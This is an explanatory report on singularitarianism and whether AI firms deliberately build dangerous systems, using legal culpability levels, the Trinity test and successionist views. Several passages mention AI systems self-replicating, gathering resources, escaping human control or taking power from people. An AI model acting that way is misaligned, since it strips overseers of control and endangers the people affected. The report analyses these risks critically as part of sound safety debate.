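# Singularitarian belief and the question of deliberate danger in AI development

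## What singularitarians believe and how the question of motive arose

Singularitarianism is the belief that a technological singularity is likely and would be desirable if well guided, and that people should act to bring it about safely. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that events pass beyond human prediction or control. Small circles of futurists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s in science fiction, magazines and mailing lists. It has since become a political issue. Several companies now say they intend to build machines more capable than people, and their leaders have warned that such machines could be catastrophic. Some critics conclude that part of the industry wants the singularity, or wants machines to replace humanity, and deliberately invites the danger. Others think that money, rivalry, self-deception and honest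 disagreement about the risk are enough to explain the same conduct.

David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, gave both kinds of explanation in one answer when he testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons on 2 February 2026. Luc Thériault, a member for the Bloc Québécois, had asked what to make of companies that warn about their own products but keep developing them. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Krueger replied that developers believe somebody else will do it if they do not, and that they want to make a great deal of money. He said some also want to "usher in this new species", meaning that they would like AI to replace humanity and regard the change as the next step in evolution. This view is now often called successionism. The phrase about a species came from another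 witness, Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and chair of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Earlier in the hearing, Tegmark had warned that robots able to build more robots would meet the definition of a species.

Krueger did not present these motives as mutually exclusive. He attributed the last one only to "some people", and in the same answer he described chief executives as desperate, a few years from building something that scares them and hoping that someone will step in to defuse the race. A person can want the money and still fear the technology, and a company can employ both frightened and eager people.

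He named nobody, though, and referred only to many public comments by people in the industry, so his remark is a lead to follow up and not yet evidence about any particular developer. He is also a campaigner. He told the committee that he initiated the 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which lists him as chief executive of an organisation called Evitable, he welcomed Canadian lawmakers' call for an international prohibition on superintelligence. The other witnesses share most of his fears but emphasise other causes. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, answered the same question by pointing to the race. He said that two heads of AI companies had stated at Davos a couple of weeks before that they would like to slow down but felt unable to. Tegmark called what the companies do "very reckless"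 but said that he blamed the lack of proper incentives, not the companies.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The term has no exact boundary. Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, use it in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence over a range of tasks, and they say they have no very precise definition in mind. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. Aguirre described it to the Canadian committee as AI that competes with humanity as a whole and not just with the best individuals.

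Singularitarians expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Suppose someone builds a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people could. That successor could design a still better one, and so on. Good thought people would not need to invent anything else after the first such machine, provided it was docile and would explain how to keep it under control. His argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but a runaway also requires that improvements not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Nobody has settled by reasoning alone whether that condition holds. Aguirre treated the scenario as a current business plan, telling the committee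 that multiple companies have explicitly said they are building AI that improves itself recursively.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, applied the word "singularity" to these ideas. In 1983, as Fisher and Severini recount, he argued that the singularity's arrival was more certain than the technical process that would produce it. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three mechanisms that would drive it: the steady acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. He reasoned that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first because so much would be at stake. Rivalry has therefore been part of singularitarian theory since 1993, well before any of today's leading AI companies existed, which makes it harder to treat "ideology" and "the race" as separate explanations.

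Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or users intend. Krueger told the committee that this is hard because developers train these systems rather than write them line by line, so they can instil goals only approximately. In Krueger's account, even a small error might matter in a very capable system, because the system could take resources that people need to live and use them for its own ends.

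People in the field often estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and each person's estimate is called their p(doom). In his opening statement, also on openparliament.ca, Aguirre said that many of the builders put the odds at 10 to 20 per cent, and that some experts outside the companies put them higher. He was reporting other people's estimates, which are personal judgements because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency.

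### What "singularitarian" has meant

Ideas of this kind are older than the word. Fisher and Severini trace them back to the American historian Henry Adams, who applied the doubling rate of coal extraction to human thought and predicted that progress would approach a straight line to infinity by 2025. The mathematician John von Neumann said in conversation that technology was approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. By 2013, one survey had distinguished at least nine overlapping theories of what the singularity is.

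Mark Plus, a member of a Californian group of technological optimists called the Extropians, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean a person who believes the concept of a singularity. His definition required only belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, wanted the word for a movement. He later recalled, in a passage reproduced on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, that he asked Plus for ownership of the word, obtained it, and defined it "to involve activism".

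*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a singularitarian, in the new sense, as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". Yudkowsky dated the text 1 January 2000 and revised it in April 2001. Among other conditions, his definition requires the singularity to be a natural event that people cause with technology, and to be for everyone. Anyone hoping for a religious apocalypse should therefore use another name for it. Yudkowsky also wrote that a person who plans to upload her own mind first and leave the rest of humanity behind is trying to cause a singularity but is not a singularitarian.

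He deliberately kept motives out of the definition. A person could qualify out of altruism, curiosity, or even a wish for godhood, as long as they believed godhood was open to everyone. Someone who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity could also qualify, provided they expected to die with everyone else. An outsider therefore can't infer much about what a singularitarian, in the original activist sense, hopes will happen to humanity.

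Later accounts usually include safety in the meaning of singularitarianism. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, an entry on the forum that Yudkowsky founded, describes early singularitarianism as an activist stance aimed at a singularity that benefits humanity as a whole. That fairly describes what the movement became, but the definition of 2000 includes no such requirement. In the same document, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the singularity "as fast as possible". He saw haste as a precaution because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at molecular scale, to lead to a short, planet-wide war. He thought someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he preferred the superintelligence to come first because an intelligence can have a conscience.

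He then considered a worse case, in which any superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, including him. He wrote that this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all humanity could share, though a much less attractive one than the good outcome he was working for. This first-hand statement comes close to the wish that critics now ascribe to some AI developers. But he was about twenty-one and writing about a hypothetical, and he later moved the whole text to a part of his website labelled obsolete.

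Safety entered singularitarian thinking through Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose makers have given it goals that are good for people. His view was still changing in the April 2001 revision. He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, and he had assumed that such ethics would look like kindness, but he now thought matters were more complicated. According to the movement's own *Singularitarian FAQ*, the chances of the singularity going wrong were high for the time being, because nobody had enough experience of writing a general intelligence to do it safely, but they would fall as experience grew. Safety thus became part of what activist singularitarians meant, although Yudkowsky had not put it into the definition.

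Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later joined Google, brought the word "singularitarian" to its largest audience and defined it most loosely. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, a singularitarian is anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life, whether or not they work to bring it about. Kurzweil's forecast rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He concedes that any single technology grows quickly for a time and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he argues that each technology builds on the previous one and climbs more steeply, so the whole series keeps growing exponentially. He expected human and machine intelligence to fuse in the mid-2040s, and he has called the singularity humanity's "destiny". Fisher and Severini note that many critics accuse him of leaving science for something closer to religion.

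Calling a company founder a singularitarian could therefore mean that he believes a singularity is coming, that he has thought about what it means for him, or that he is working to cause one. Only the third meaning concerns his purpose, and it does not imply that he wants anyone harmed.

### From the Extropians to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Singularitarianism came out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other limits of the human body and mind. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, defined transhumanism in 1990 as a family of philosophies that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form. More (2001) repeated the definition in a lexicon of Extropian terms and named "singularitarian" as one of the obvious words he had yet to add. The definition can cover both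 a person who lives for centuries with a sharper memory and a machine that isn't derived from any particular person, and transhumanists have never agreed on how much of humanity should survive the transition.

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, More started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, and an email list followed in 1991 and conferences from 1992. The Observer (1995) described the group to British readers as a mixture of free-market economics, science fiction and cryonics, with its own handshake and T-shirts. Yudkowsky found some of this a hindrance. In a 1996 exchange on the Extropians' list, preserved in a reply by a member calling himself Twirlip of Greymist (1996), he urged others to avoid the word "Extropian" where they could, since "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

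Yudkowsky set out a programme in *The Plan to Singularity*, writing that he intended to spend his life making it real. In July 2000 he and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, created the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the development of AI. Within about eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence brings benevolence, and he turned from how to build a powerful AI to how to build a friendly one.

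The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and began holding the Singularity Summit the next year, at first with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. At the summits, researchers, investors and futurists discussed the promise and risks of advanced AI. In December 2012 the institute sold the summit and the Singularity name to Singularity University, a separate body. A month later, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

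MIRI's position today is close to the reverse of its founder's in 2000. Under the principle Yudkowsky called Nonsuppression, one of his *Principles*, singularitarians should not try to ban or regulate even technologies they think will destroy the world, because a ban would hand the work to rogue states and terrorists and because fear of one technology spreads to others. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would press for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly states its thesis. They still expect superintelligence to be possible and overwhelmingly powerful, but their view of what it would do has changed.

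Not everyone who keeps the old name is an enthusiast either. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, David Wood, a British futurist who has "singularitarian" printed on his business card, lists the beliefs that the word stands for. They include the belief that AGI would be very hard to control and that some of its possible outcomes are profoundly good and others deeply harmful. In one of the failures he imagines, a company in a hurry to be first disables safeguards that it mistakenly considers too strict, though no one involved wants a disaster.

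The movement thus produced some of the most enthusiastic advocates of superintelligence as well as the people most determined to prevent it. That a developer once attended a summit or read the same books is therefore weak evidence that they want humanity replaced, since the same is true of MIRI's staff. The shared history still matters, because Fisher and Severini argue that singularitarian assumptions shape how many technical experts think about AGI, long after the label went out of fashion, and that believing in a transformative AGI itself creates pressure to get there first. A firm convinced that the singularity must come has a reason to race that a sceptical firm lacks, even if nobody in it wants the singularity to happen. Krueger's first motive, that someone else will do it anyway, may be partly a product of the belief he was trying to separate from it.

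This report compares two claims. The first is that leading AI companies deliberately build dangerous systems because their founders or staff want a singularity or want machines to succeed humanity. The second is that most developers don't want to create such danger, and act as they do because of money, rivalry, self-deception and honest disagreement about the risk.

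## Purpose, recklessness and negligence

Every company that trains a large AI model does so deliberately. Saying that it deliberately builds a dangerous system makes a further claim about the danger. Showing that a company deliberately built a product it knew might be dangerous does not establish that the company wanted the danger.

Criminal lawyers have long worked on this distinction. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, defines four mental states. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the drafters wanted legislatures to use only these terms and to drop words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning. The terms are also useful outside the courts because their meanings are fixed. Using them is not a judgment about whether anyone has broken a law.

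### A ladder of mental states

For a harmful result, such as a large number of deaths, the four tests are ordered from most to least culpable. Honest error is a fifth level, drawn from the provisions on mistake, which make a mistake a defence if it rules out the mental state the offence requires.

| State of mind | Test for a harmful result | What it would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
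| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to cause the result | Builds a system so that it will displace or kill people |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants something else, but is sure that catastrophe will come with it |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Thinks catastrophe a real possibility and goes ahead without a good enough reason |
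| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | Misses a danger that a careful developer would have seen |
| Honest error | The person makes a reasonable mistake | Examines the danger carefully and gets the answer wrong |

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary imprudence doesn't count.

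LawShelf, a site that teaches law, illustrates the two highest levels of culpability, purpose and knowledge, with a woman who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to kill two of the passengers. All one hundred people on board die. She kills two with purpose and the other ninety-eight with knowledge, because she doesn't want them to die but knows they will.

Purpose does not depend on how likely the outcome is. A developer who wants machines to replace people, and works towards it, acts with purpose even if he thinks he has a 1% chance of success. If he instead dreads that outcome but thinks it has a 50% chance of happening, he is at most reckless. You therefore can't tell from someone's p(doom) alone whether they want the catastrophe.

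Knowledge requires near-certainty, and few people who were nearly certain that AI would cause extinction would keep building it unless they wanted that outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain, campaign to stop the work. In practice, the dispute is over whether AI developers act purposely, recklessly or negligently. Ruling out purpose may still leave them seriously culpable, since the homicide provisions that Open Casebook reprints count some reckless killings as murder, alongside purposeful and knowing ones.

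### Motive, intention and side effects

An intention is what a person aims to bring about, and a motive is their reason for aiming at it. Two founders can both intend to build a superintelligence while one wants money and the other hopes to cure diseases. Krueger's answer to the Canadian committee mixed the two, since money is a motive that can go with many intentions, while ushering in a new species is an intention. Someone who believes that machines would suffer less than people do could even have a kind motive for ushering in that species. That person would still be acting with purpose, because the test for purpose concerns only the result they are trying to cause.

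Moral philosophers draw a similar line between intended and merely foreseen harm. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, sometimes allows a person to cause harm that would otherwise be wrong. The act itself must be good or neutral. The person must intend the good effect and must not intend the harm, either as an end or as a means. The good must be great enough to justify the harm, and the person must take care to keep the harm small. Philosophers usually illustrate this with two bomber pilots. One attacks a munitions factory, foreseeing that people living beside it will die, and the other attacks the houses to break the enemy's will. The doctrine may permit the first raid, but it forbids the second even if no more people would die.

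Under the doctrine of double effect, a developer who foresees a chance of disaster but doesn't want it meets the condition about intention. The doctrine doesn't excuse side effects in general, so he must also show that the good is weighty enough to justify the risk and that he has taken due care. Most safety campaigners attack him on these two points.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, object that the people beside the factory lose exactly what the people in the houses lose. Other philosophers think that intentions matter when we judge a person's character but do not settle whether the act is permissible. Another objection is that people can redescribe their intentions too easily. The pilot who bombs the houses might claim that he only needs the residents to seem dead until the war is over, and that their actual deaths are a side effect. A successionist could similarly claim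 to aim only at a flourishing machine civilisation, while foreseeing that it would leave no room for people.

These objections mostly concern blame and permission. The distinction still helps predict what people will do. Someone who foresees a harm but doesn't want it has reason to welcome an easy way to prevent it, while someone who wants the harm has reason to refuse.

A developer can want a dangerous capability without wanting the danger. For example, a company may want a model that finds software flaws because customers will pay to have their own flaws found, even though a thief could use the same skill. The danger is deliberate only if the developer wants it as an end or as a means. A successionist might want it as an end, and someone else might want it as a means, hoping to scare governments into acting. The claim that companies build dangerous systems on purpose is true only if they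 want the danger in one of these ways.

### Willful indifference

*TASRA*, a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies by the UC Berkeley computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), places a type of harm between accident and malice. It classifies harms using up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who made the technology. Is one group primarily accountable for it? Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? Did they intend harm? Were they acting for a state? The answers place every case in one of six types of risk.

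Willful indifference is the type in which the creators anticipate harm they do not intend, and allow it as a side effect of a main goal such as profit or influence. In the illustrative story, a company called X-corp uses an automated system to test changes to its product. The system finds that the company gains users when its users cause one another problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing because nobody can interpret the testing system, and X-corp keeps growing.

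Critch and Russell distinguish wilful indifference from weaponisation by criminals or states, where the AI is meant to cause harm. A terrorist whose weapon hurt nobody would have failed, whereas a manufacturer would lose nothing if its factory stopped polluting at no cost.

Critch and Russell's scheme only partly matches the ladder of purpose, recklessness and negligence. They introduce willful indifference by describing creators who are unconcerned about moral consequences. But a developer who worries constantly, spends heavily on safety and builds anyway also fits this category under their questions, because he too anticipates a risk and doesn't intend harm. Recklessness is a better test for him because it depends on whether the risk was justified. The questions also cover what creators expected but not what they should have expected, so they don't distinguish negligence from honest error.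 A private successionist would come under "criminal weaponization", but only if replacing humanity counts as harm, which he may deny.

### Five developers

A developer who merely wants AI to replace humanity does not meet any of the Code's levels of culpability, because purpose requires that he act in order to bring the replacement about. He may attach conditions to his goal, for instance that the machines be conscious and wiser than people. Under the Code, a conditional purpose is still a purpose unless the condition removes the harm. Requiring every living person's free consent might remove it, but requiring wise machines does not, because people would still be displaced.

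Another developer puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and builds anyway. He doesn't want the disaster and isn't practically certain of it, but he is aware of the risk, so he is reckless if he can't justify taking it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, argues that the developer can't. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that an AI developer has an even stronger duty to hold back, because far more lives are at stake, nobody can calculate the odds reliably, and the developer, unlike the taxi driver, doesn't ask the people he puts at risk.

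The developer might reply that the possible benefits are vast enough to outweigh the risk, and that the risk would remain even if he held back. If a rival would otherwise build the same system with a 20 per cent risk, building it first with a 10 per cent risk could make everyone safer. But that is true only if his entry doesn't speed up the rival's work, and every rival can make the same argument about him.

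Even people who accept some risk of extinction need to say how large a risk they would take, and how often. Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept to continue with AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because if every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

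No one can check the 10 per cent figure either. Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, defends the courts' view that a jury must establish how probable the harm really was, while other theorists doubt that objective probabilities should decide whether conduct is lawful. No jury could establish the probability of harm from superintelligence, so the developer's belief may be the firmest fact available.

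A third developer builds a hazardous capability to study defences against it. She creates the capability on purpose, but she wants to prevent the harm it could cause. Her position on the ladder depends on how she contains it. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, researchers generate a large volume of artificial hate speech to train a system to detect it, and the collection leaks onto the internet. If the researchers took every reasonable precaution, the leak is an honest accident. If they grossly neglected security without noticing, they were negligent, and if they knew it was weak and carried on, they were reckless.

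Someone who sincerely thinks there is no risk can't be reckless, because he isn't consciously disregarding one. He may be right, but he may also be negligent if no careful person in his position would believe this.

Häggström calls ignorance of the risk an "untenable" explanation for the conduct of the leading companies' heads. He cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in 2023 described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Both men signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. These public remarks show that they knew of a risk from advanced AI in general, but not that anyone thought a particular release carried it. A chief executive could sincerely believe both that superintelligence might kill everyone and that this year's model cannot. Häggström, who admits that speculating about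 other people's psychology is fraught, offers explanations that involve no wish for harm: the belief that someone else would do it anyway, the belief that one's own company should get there first, overconfidence about alignment, and commercial incentives. He adds that these explanations do not excuse the conduct.

The last developer strongly suspects that a model can copy itself to other computers, but cancels the test for it because she would rather not find out. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. The Code treats a person as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes it is not. The rule covers facts, such as what the model can do, but not predictions about what will happen after its release. She could therefore count as knowing that the model can copy itself and still be only reckless about a disaster.

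Under the exception for actual belief, if she later persuades herself that the model is harmless, she no longer knows of the ability in the Code's sense and may be merely negligent. This is awkward because motivated reasoning can then lower a person's apparent culpability without reducing the danger.

### The Trinity test and GPT-4

The best-known precedent for risking everyone's life is Trinity, the first nuclear explosion, which American scientists set off in New Mexico in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, trace the fear of igniting the atmosphere to a 1942 meeting at Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release more energy and heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer went to discuss it with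 Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, and they concluded that they needed further experiments. Hans Bethe, head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of ignition was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a classified report the following year. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to production the safety factor. Loss always exceeded production, although the margin narrowed as the temperature rose. They had assumed a high rate of fusion, based on the size of the nuclei, and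 later measurements at Oak Ridge showed the true rate was lower.

Accounts of what people believed before the test conflict. Bethe said he had been completely certain. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that his one worry on the day was that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped to design, might not work. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that in 1982 he said of Teller's idea, "I didn't believe it from the first minute". Compton recalled, in an account the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959, that the project should go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, passed on an account in which Enrico Fermi put the chance as high as 10 per cent, and said the reassuring calculations came only after the test. Bethe's recollections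 and Wiescher and Langanke's chronology both count against that claim about the calculations.

If these recollections are accurate, people on the same project belong in different places on the ladder. Bethe saw no risk, had good grounds, and was right. Compton accepted a tiny risk, so whether he was reckless depends on whether the war justified it. Anyone who believed there was a 10 per cent chance and went ahead would probably count as reckless. None of them wanted to burn the atmosphere, though they were all building a weapon meant to kill. A person can act with purpose towards one harm and recklessly, or innocently, towards another.

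Häggström compares Trinity with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The report on atmospheric ignition ends by calling further work "highly desirable". OpenAI judged in its technical report that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of replicating and gathering resources by itself, and added that a full account of these risks would take more research. Häggström observes that the people in charge went ahead in both cases.

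The wording is similar, but Häggström's comparison is weaker than he suggests. The physicists wrote their cautious sentence in 1946, so nobody at Trinity could have read it before going ahead with the test. In July 1945 the scientists had Bethe's estimate and no measurements. The physicists could also argue from known laws that the reaction would die out even on pessimistic assumptions, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory for judging how close a model is to being dangerous. That makes the AI developer's position worse than Häggström's parallel suggests. In the developer's favour, GPT-4 followed weaker models that OpenAI had already observed in use, while Trinity had no smaller predecessor.

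Ord (2022) gives broader reasons for caution in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. The new technologies he had in mind, including AI, are not weapons, the world was not on the brink of total war, and he hoped that their developers would avoid the same arms race. Aguirre's testimony in Ottawa suggests that they haven't. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he can imagine accepting the Trinity test as it happened because the evidence that it was safe was overwhelming. In his view, the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the stakes alone.

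According to a press report that appears in the blog post *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), Tegmark and three students proposed that AI companies calculate in advance a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said his own calculation gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The report gives Compton's odds as slightly under one in three million, about a ninth of the limit that Nautilus gives, so the historical number is also uncertain. A company's published estimate might be just as unreliable, but it would show that the company was aware of the risk, and the debate could then focus on whether the risk was justified.

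### Whether a company can have its own intention

The Code's levels of culpability classify an individual's state of mind, but critics usually accuse companies. The Code's definition of "person" includes corporations where relevant, but that definition doesn't show where to look for a company's state of mind.

A company can decide something that none of its directors favours. Suppose a board of three will release a model only if a rival is about to release a similar one, the safety tests are adequate, and the company needs the revenue. Each director doubts a different one of these points. The board votes on the points separately, and each point passes by two to one. The company releases the model, although every director would have voted against the release itself.

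The board in this example forms an intention to release, which is very different from an intention to endanger anyone. To form an intention to endanger people in the same way, a majority would have to vote for a premise that treated the danger as desirable, and some directors would then want the danger.

Automated procedures are harder to classify. X-corp's testing system relied on its users' problems to produce growth. A manager who chose this strategy would have intended the harm as a means, but no manager chose it. X-corp still intended the harm if a company intends whatever its procedures reliably steer towards, but not if intention requires a mind, since its managers were only indifferent and the system was optimising for the wrong target. Knowledge can also be divided within a company, as when engineers have seen a worrying test result but the executives who could stop a release have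 read only a favourable summary.

Harm may also come from several companies at once. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. They point out that there may be no well-defined "creator's intent" when several AI systems with different objectives are involved.

Anyone who accuses a company of wanting the singularity therefore has to identify where that aim lies, whether in a founder, a majority of the board, or the targets that staff must meet. A founder's remark in an interview is evidence about the founder, and about the company to the extent that he controls it or its staff have adopted his aim.

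## Beliefs about speeding up AI, merging with it and being replaced by it

People in and around the AI industry have voiced very different hopes about the singularity. Some want superintelligence only once someone knows how to make it safe, some want to merge with machines, some want AI as soon as possible, and some would be content for AI to replace humanity. Anyone who says that a founder wants the singularity should therefore also say what the founder hopes will follow it. Critics often treat evidence of one of these views as evidence of the rest.

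One person can hold several of these views, because they are about different questions. Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible, while the others are mostly about who should exist afterwards. A developer may hurry because he thinks AI will cure diseases, and someone who wants machines to inherit the world may prefer to build them slowly to get them right.

| Position | Main argument | What it implies for safety work | Does it tolerate the end of biological humanity? |
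|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious singularitarianism | Superintelligence would do vast good, and a permanent ban would forfeit it | Safety comes first, even if that takes a long time | It isn't an aim, though people might choose to change |
| Transhumanist merging | Unmodified people could not hold their own against AI | Merging is itself a safety measure, and people must survive long enough to do it | Yes, if people change by choice |
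| Accelerationism | Progress does good and delay does harm | Safety work should not slow development | Adherents differ, and some are indifferent |
| Successionism | AI could become a better bearer of value than people are | AI should be worthy of its inheritance, and need not obey people | Yes, as good or at least acceptable |

### Superintelligence, but only when it is safe

Cautious singularitarians think a superintelligence would be a great good if its makers solved alignment first. Scott Alexander, an American essayist with many readers among AI safety researchers, argued this in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker in October 2026. In one of the two visions he describes, scientists get the time and resources they need to solve alignment. In the other, governments ban smarter-than-human AI forever, which he says would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood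 or an early grave". The philosopher Émile Torres quotes the letter to attack it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026).

A cautious singularitarian can therefore accept a long delay but not a permanent refusal. Even MIRI's proposed halt fits this position, since it would not be permanent.

People who want superintelligence to be built cautiously may still want it to be in charge afterwards. Alexander's preferred course, which he calls Plan A, comes from a scenario called "AI 2040". As Torres describes it, people in that scenario willingly hand all power to trustworthy, virtuous AIs. Will Solfiac, a commentator on X, said it was shocking how many AI safety people would prefer such disempowerment to carrying on without smarter beings. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also rejected the idea, writing in November 2026 that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI",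 according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Humanity could lose control to AI without dying out. People living under an AI government could still have children and pursue their own lives, although they might never be able to take power back. Much of the dispute over who wants to replace humanity arises because "replace" can mean either outcome.

### Merging with machines

Some transhumanists think that people should merge with AI, for instance through brain implants, or become digital themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for this in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", which Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes. He wrote that "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." He guessed that people would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree, or find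 a way to merge successfully. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so everybody should be on one team. He thought a merge was probably the best case.

Altman had a broad idea of a merge. He wrote that it could mean electrodes in the brain, or that people could "all just become really close friends with a chatbot", which would leave everyone biologically human. In a 2016 interview with The New Yorker he went much further, saying "I'd love that" about having our brains uploaded into the cloud. According to Truthdig, he signed up two years later with Nectome, a start-up, to have his brain digitised when he dies.

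Truthdig calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist" and says that, in his view, superintelligence and the digital people who join it will enslave anyone who declines to merge. The quotations don't support that. In the blog post, fading away is the outcome Altman hopes to avoid. His remark about slavery described a future without any merge, in which either people enslave the AI or it enslaves them. In 2026 he told The New Yorker that winning would mean the "insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us". Altman predicts that unmodified people can't remain dominant, prefers merging to fading away, and would like to be uploaded himself. He doesn't say in any of these quotations what should happen to people who would rather stay as they are, which is a serious omission in a plan for the whole species.

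Elon Musk has also promoted merging with AI, as a defence against it. He told Axios' *Elon Musk* that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. In April 2026, he testified that the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). But this plan works only if the implants arrive before the AI that people need protection from, so someone who sincerely relies on merging has a reason to slow AI down.

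Not all transhumanists want to leave their bodies. In a 2025 interview with The New York Times, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, who had helped to fund the Singularity Summits, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said that many other questions were implicit in that one, and then answered yes. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reproduces the exchange. The hesitation became famous, but the rest of the answer is better evidence of what Thiel hopes for. He said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but he didn't want a computer program that merely simulated him. "I'd rather have my body," he said.

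### Developing AI as fast as possible

The best-known accelerationist movement is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts on X as Based Beff Jezos. Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems. On this view, the best thing people can do is help this process along by building advanced AI quickly.

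Even if the universe does tend to produce more intelligence, it does not follow that people ought to help it do so. The universe also tends toward disorder, and nobody thinks this gives people a duty to increase disorder.

Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Samuel interprets the movement as favouring speed even if it harms humanity. Verdon's words express indifference about what intelligence is made of, which is weaker than a wish for people to disappear. An indifferent person would have no reason to refuse an easy way to keep people safe, but would also see little reason to slow down for their sake. This is close to willful indifference in Critch and Russell's scheme, except that the main goal is intelligence rather than profit.

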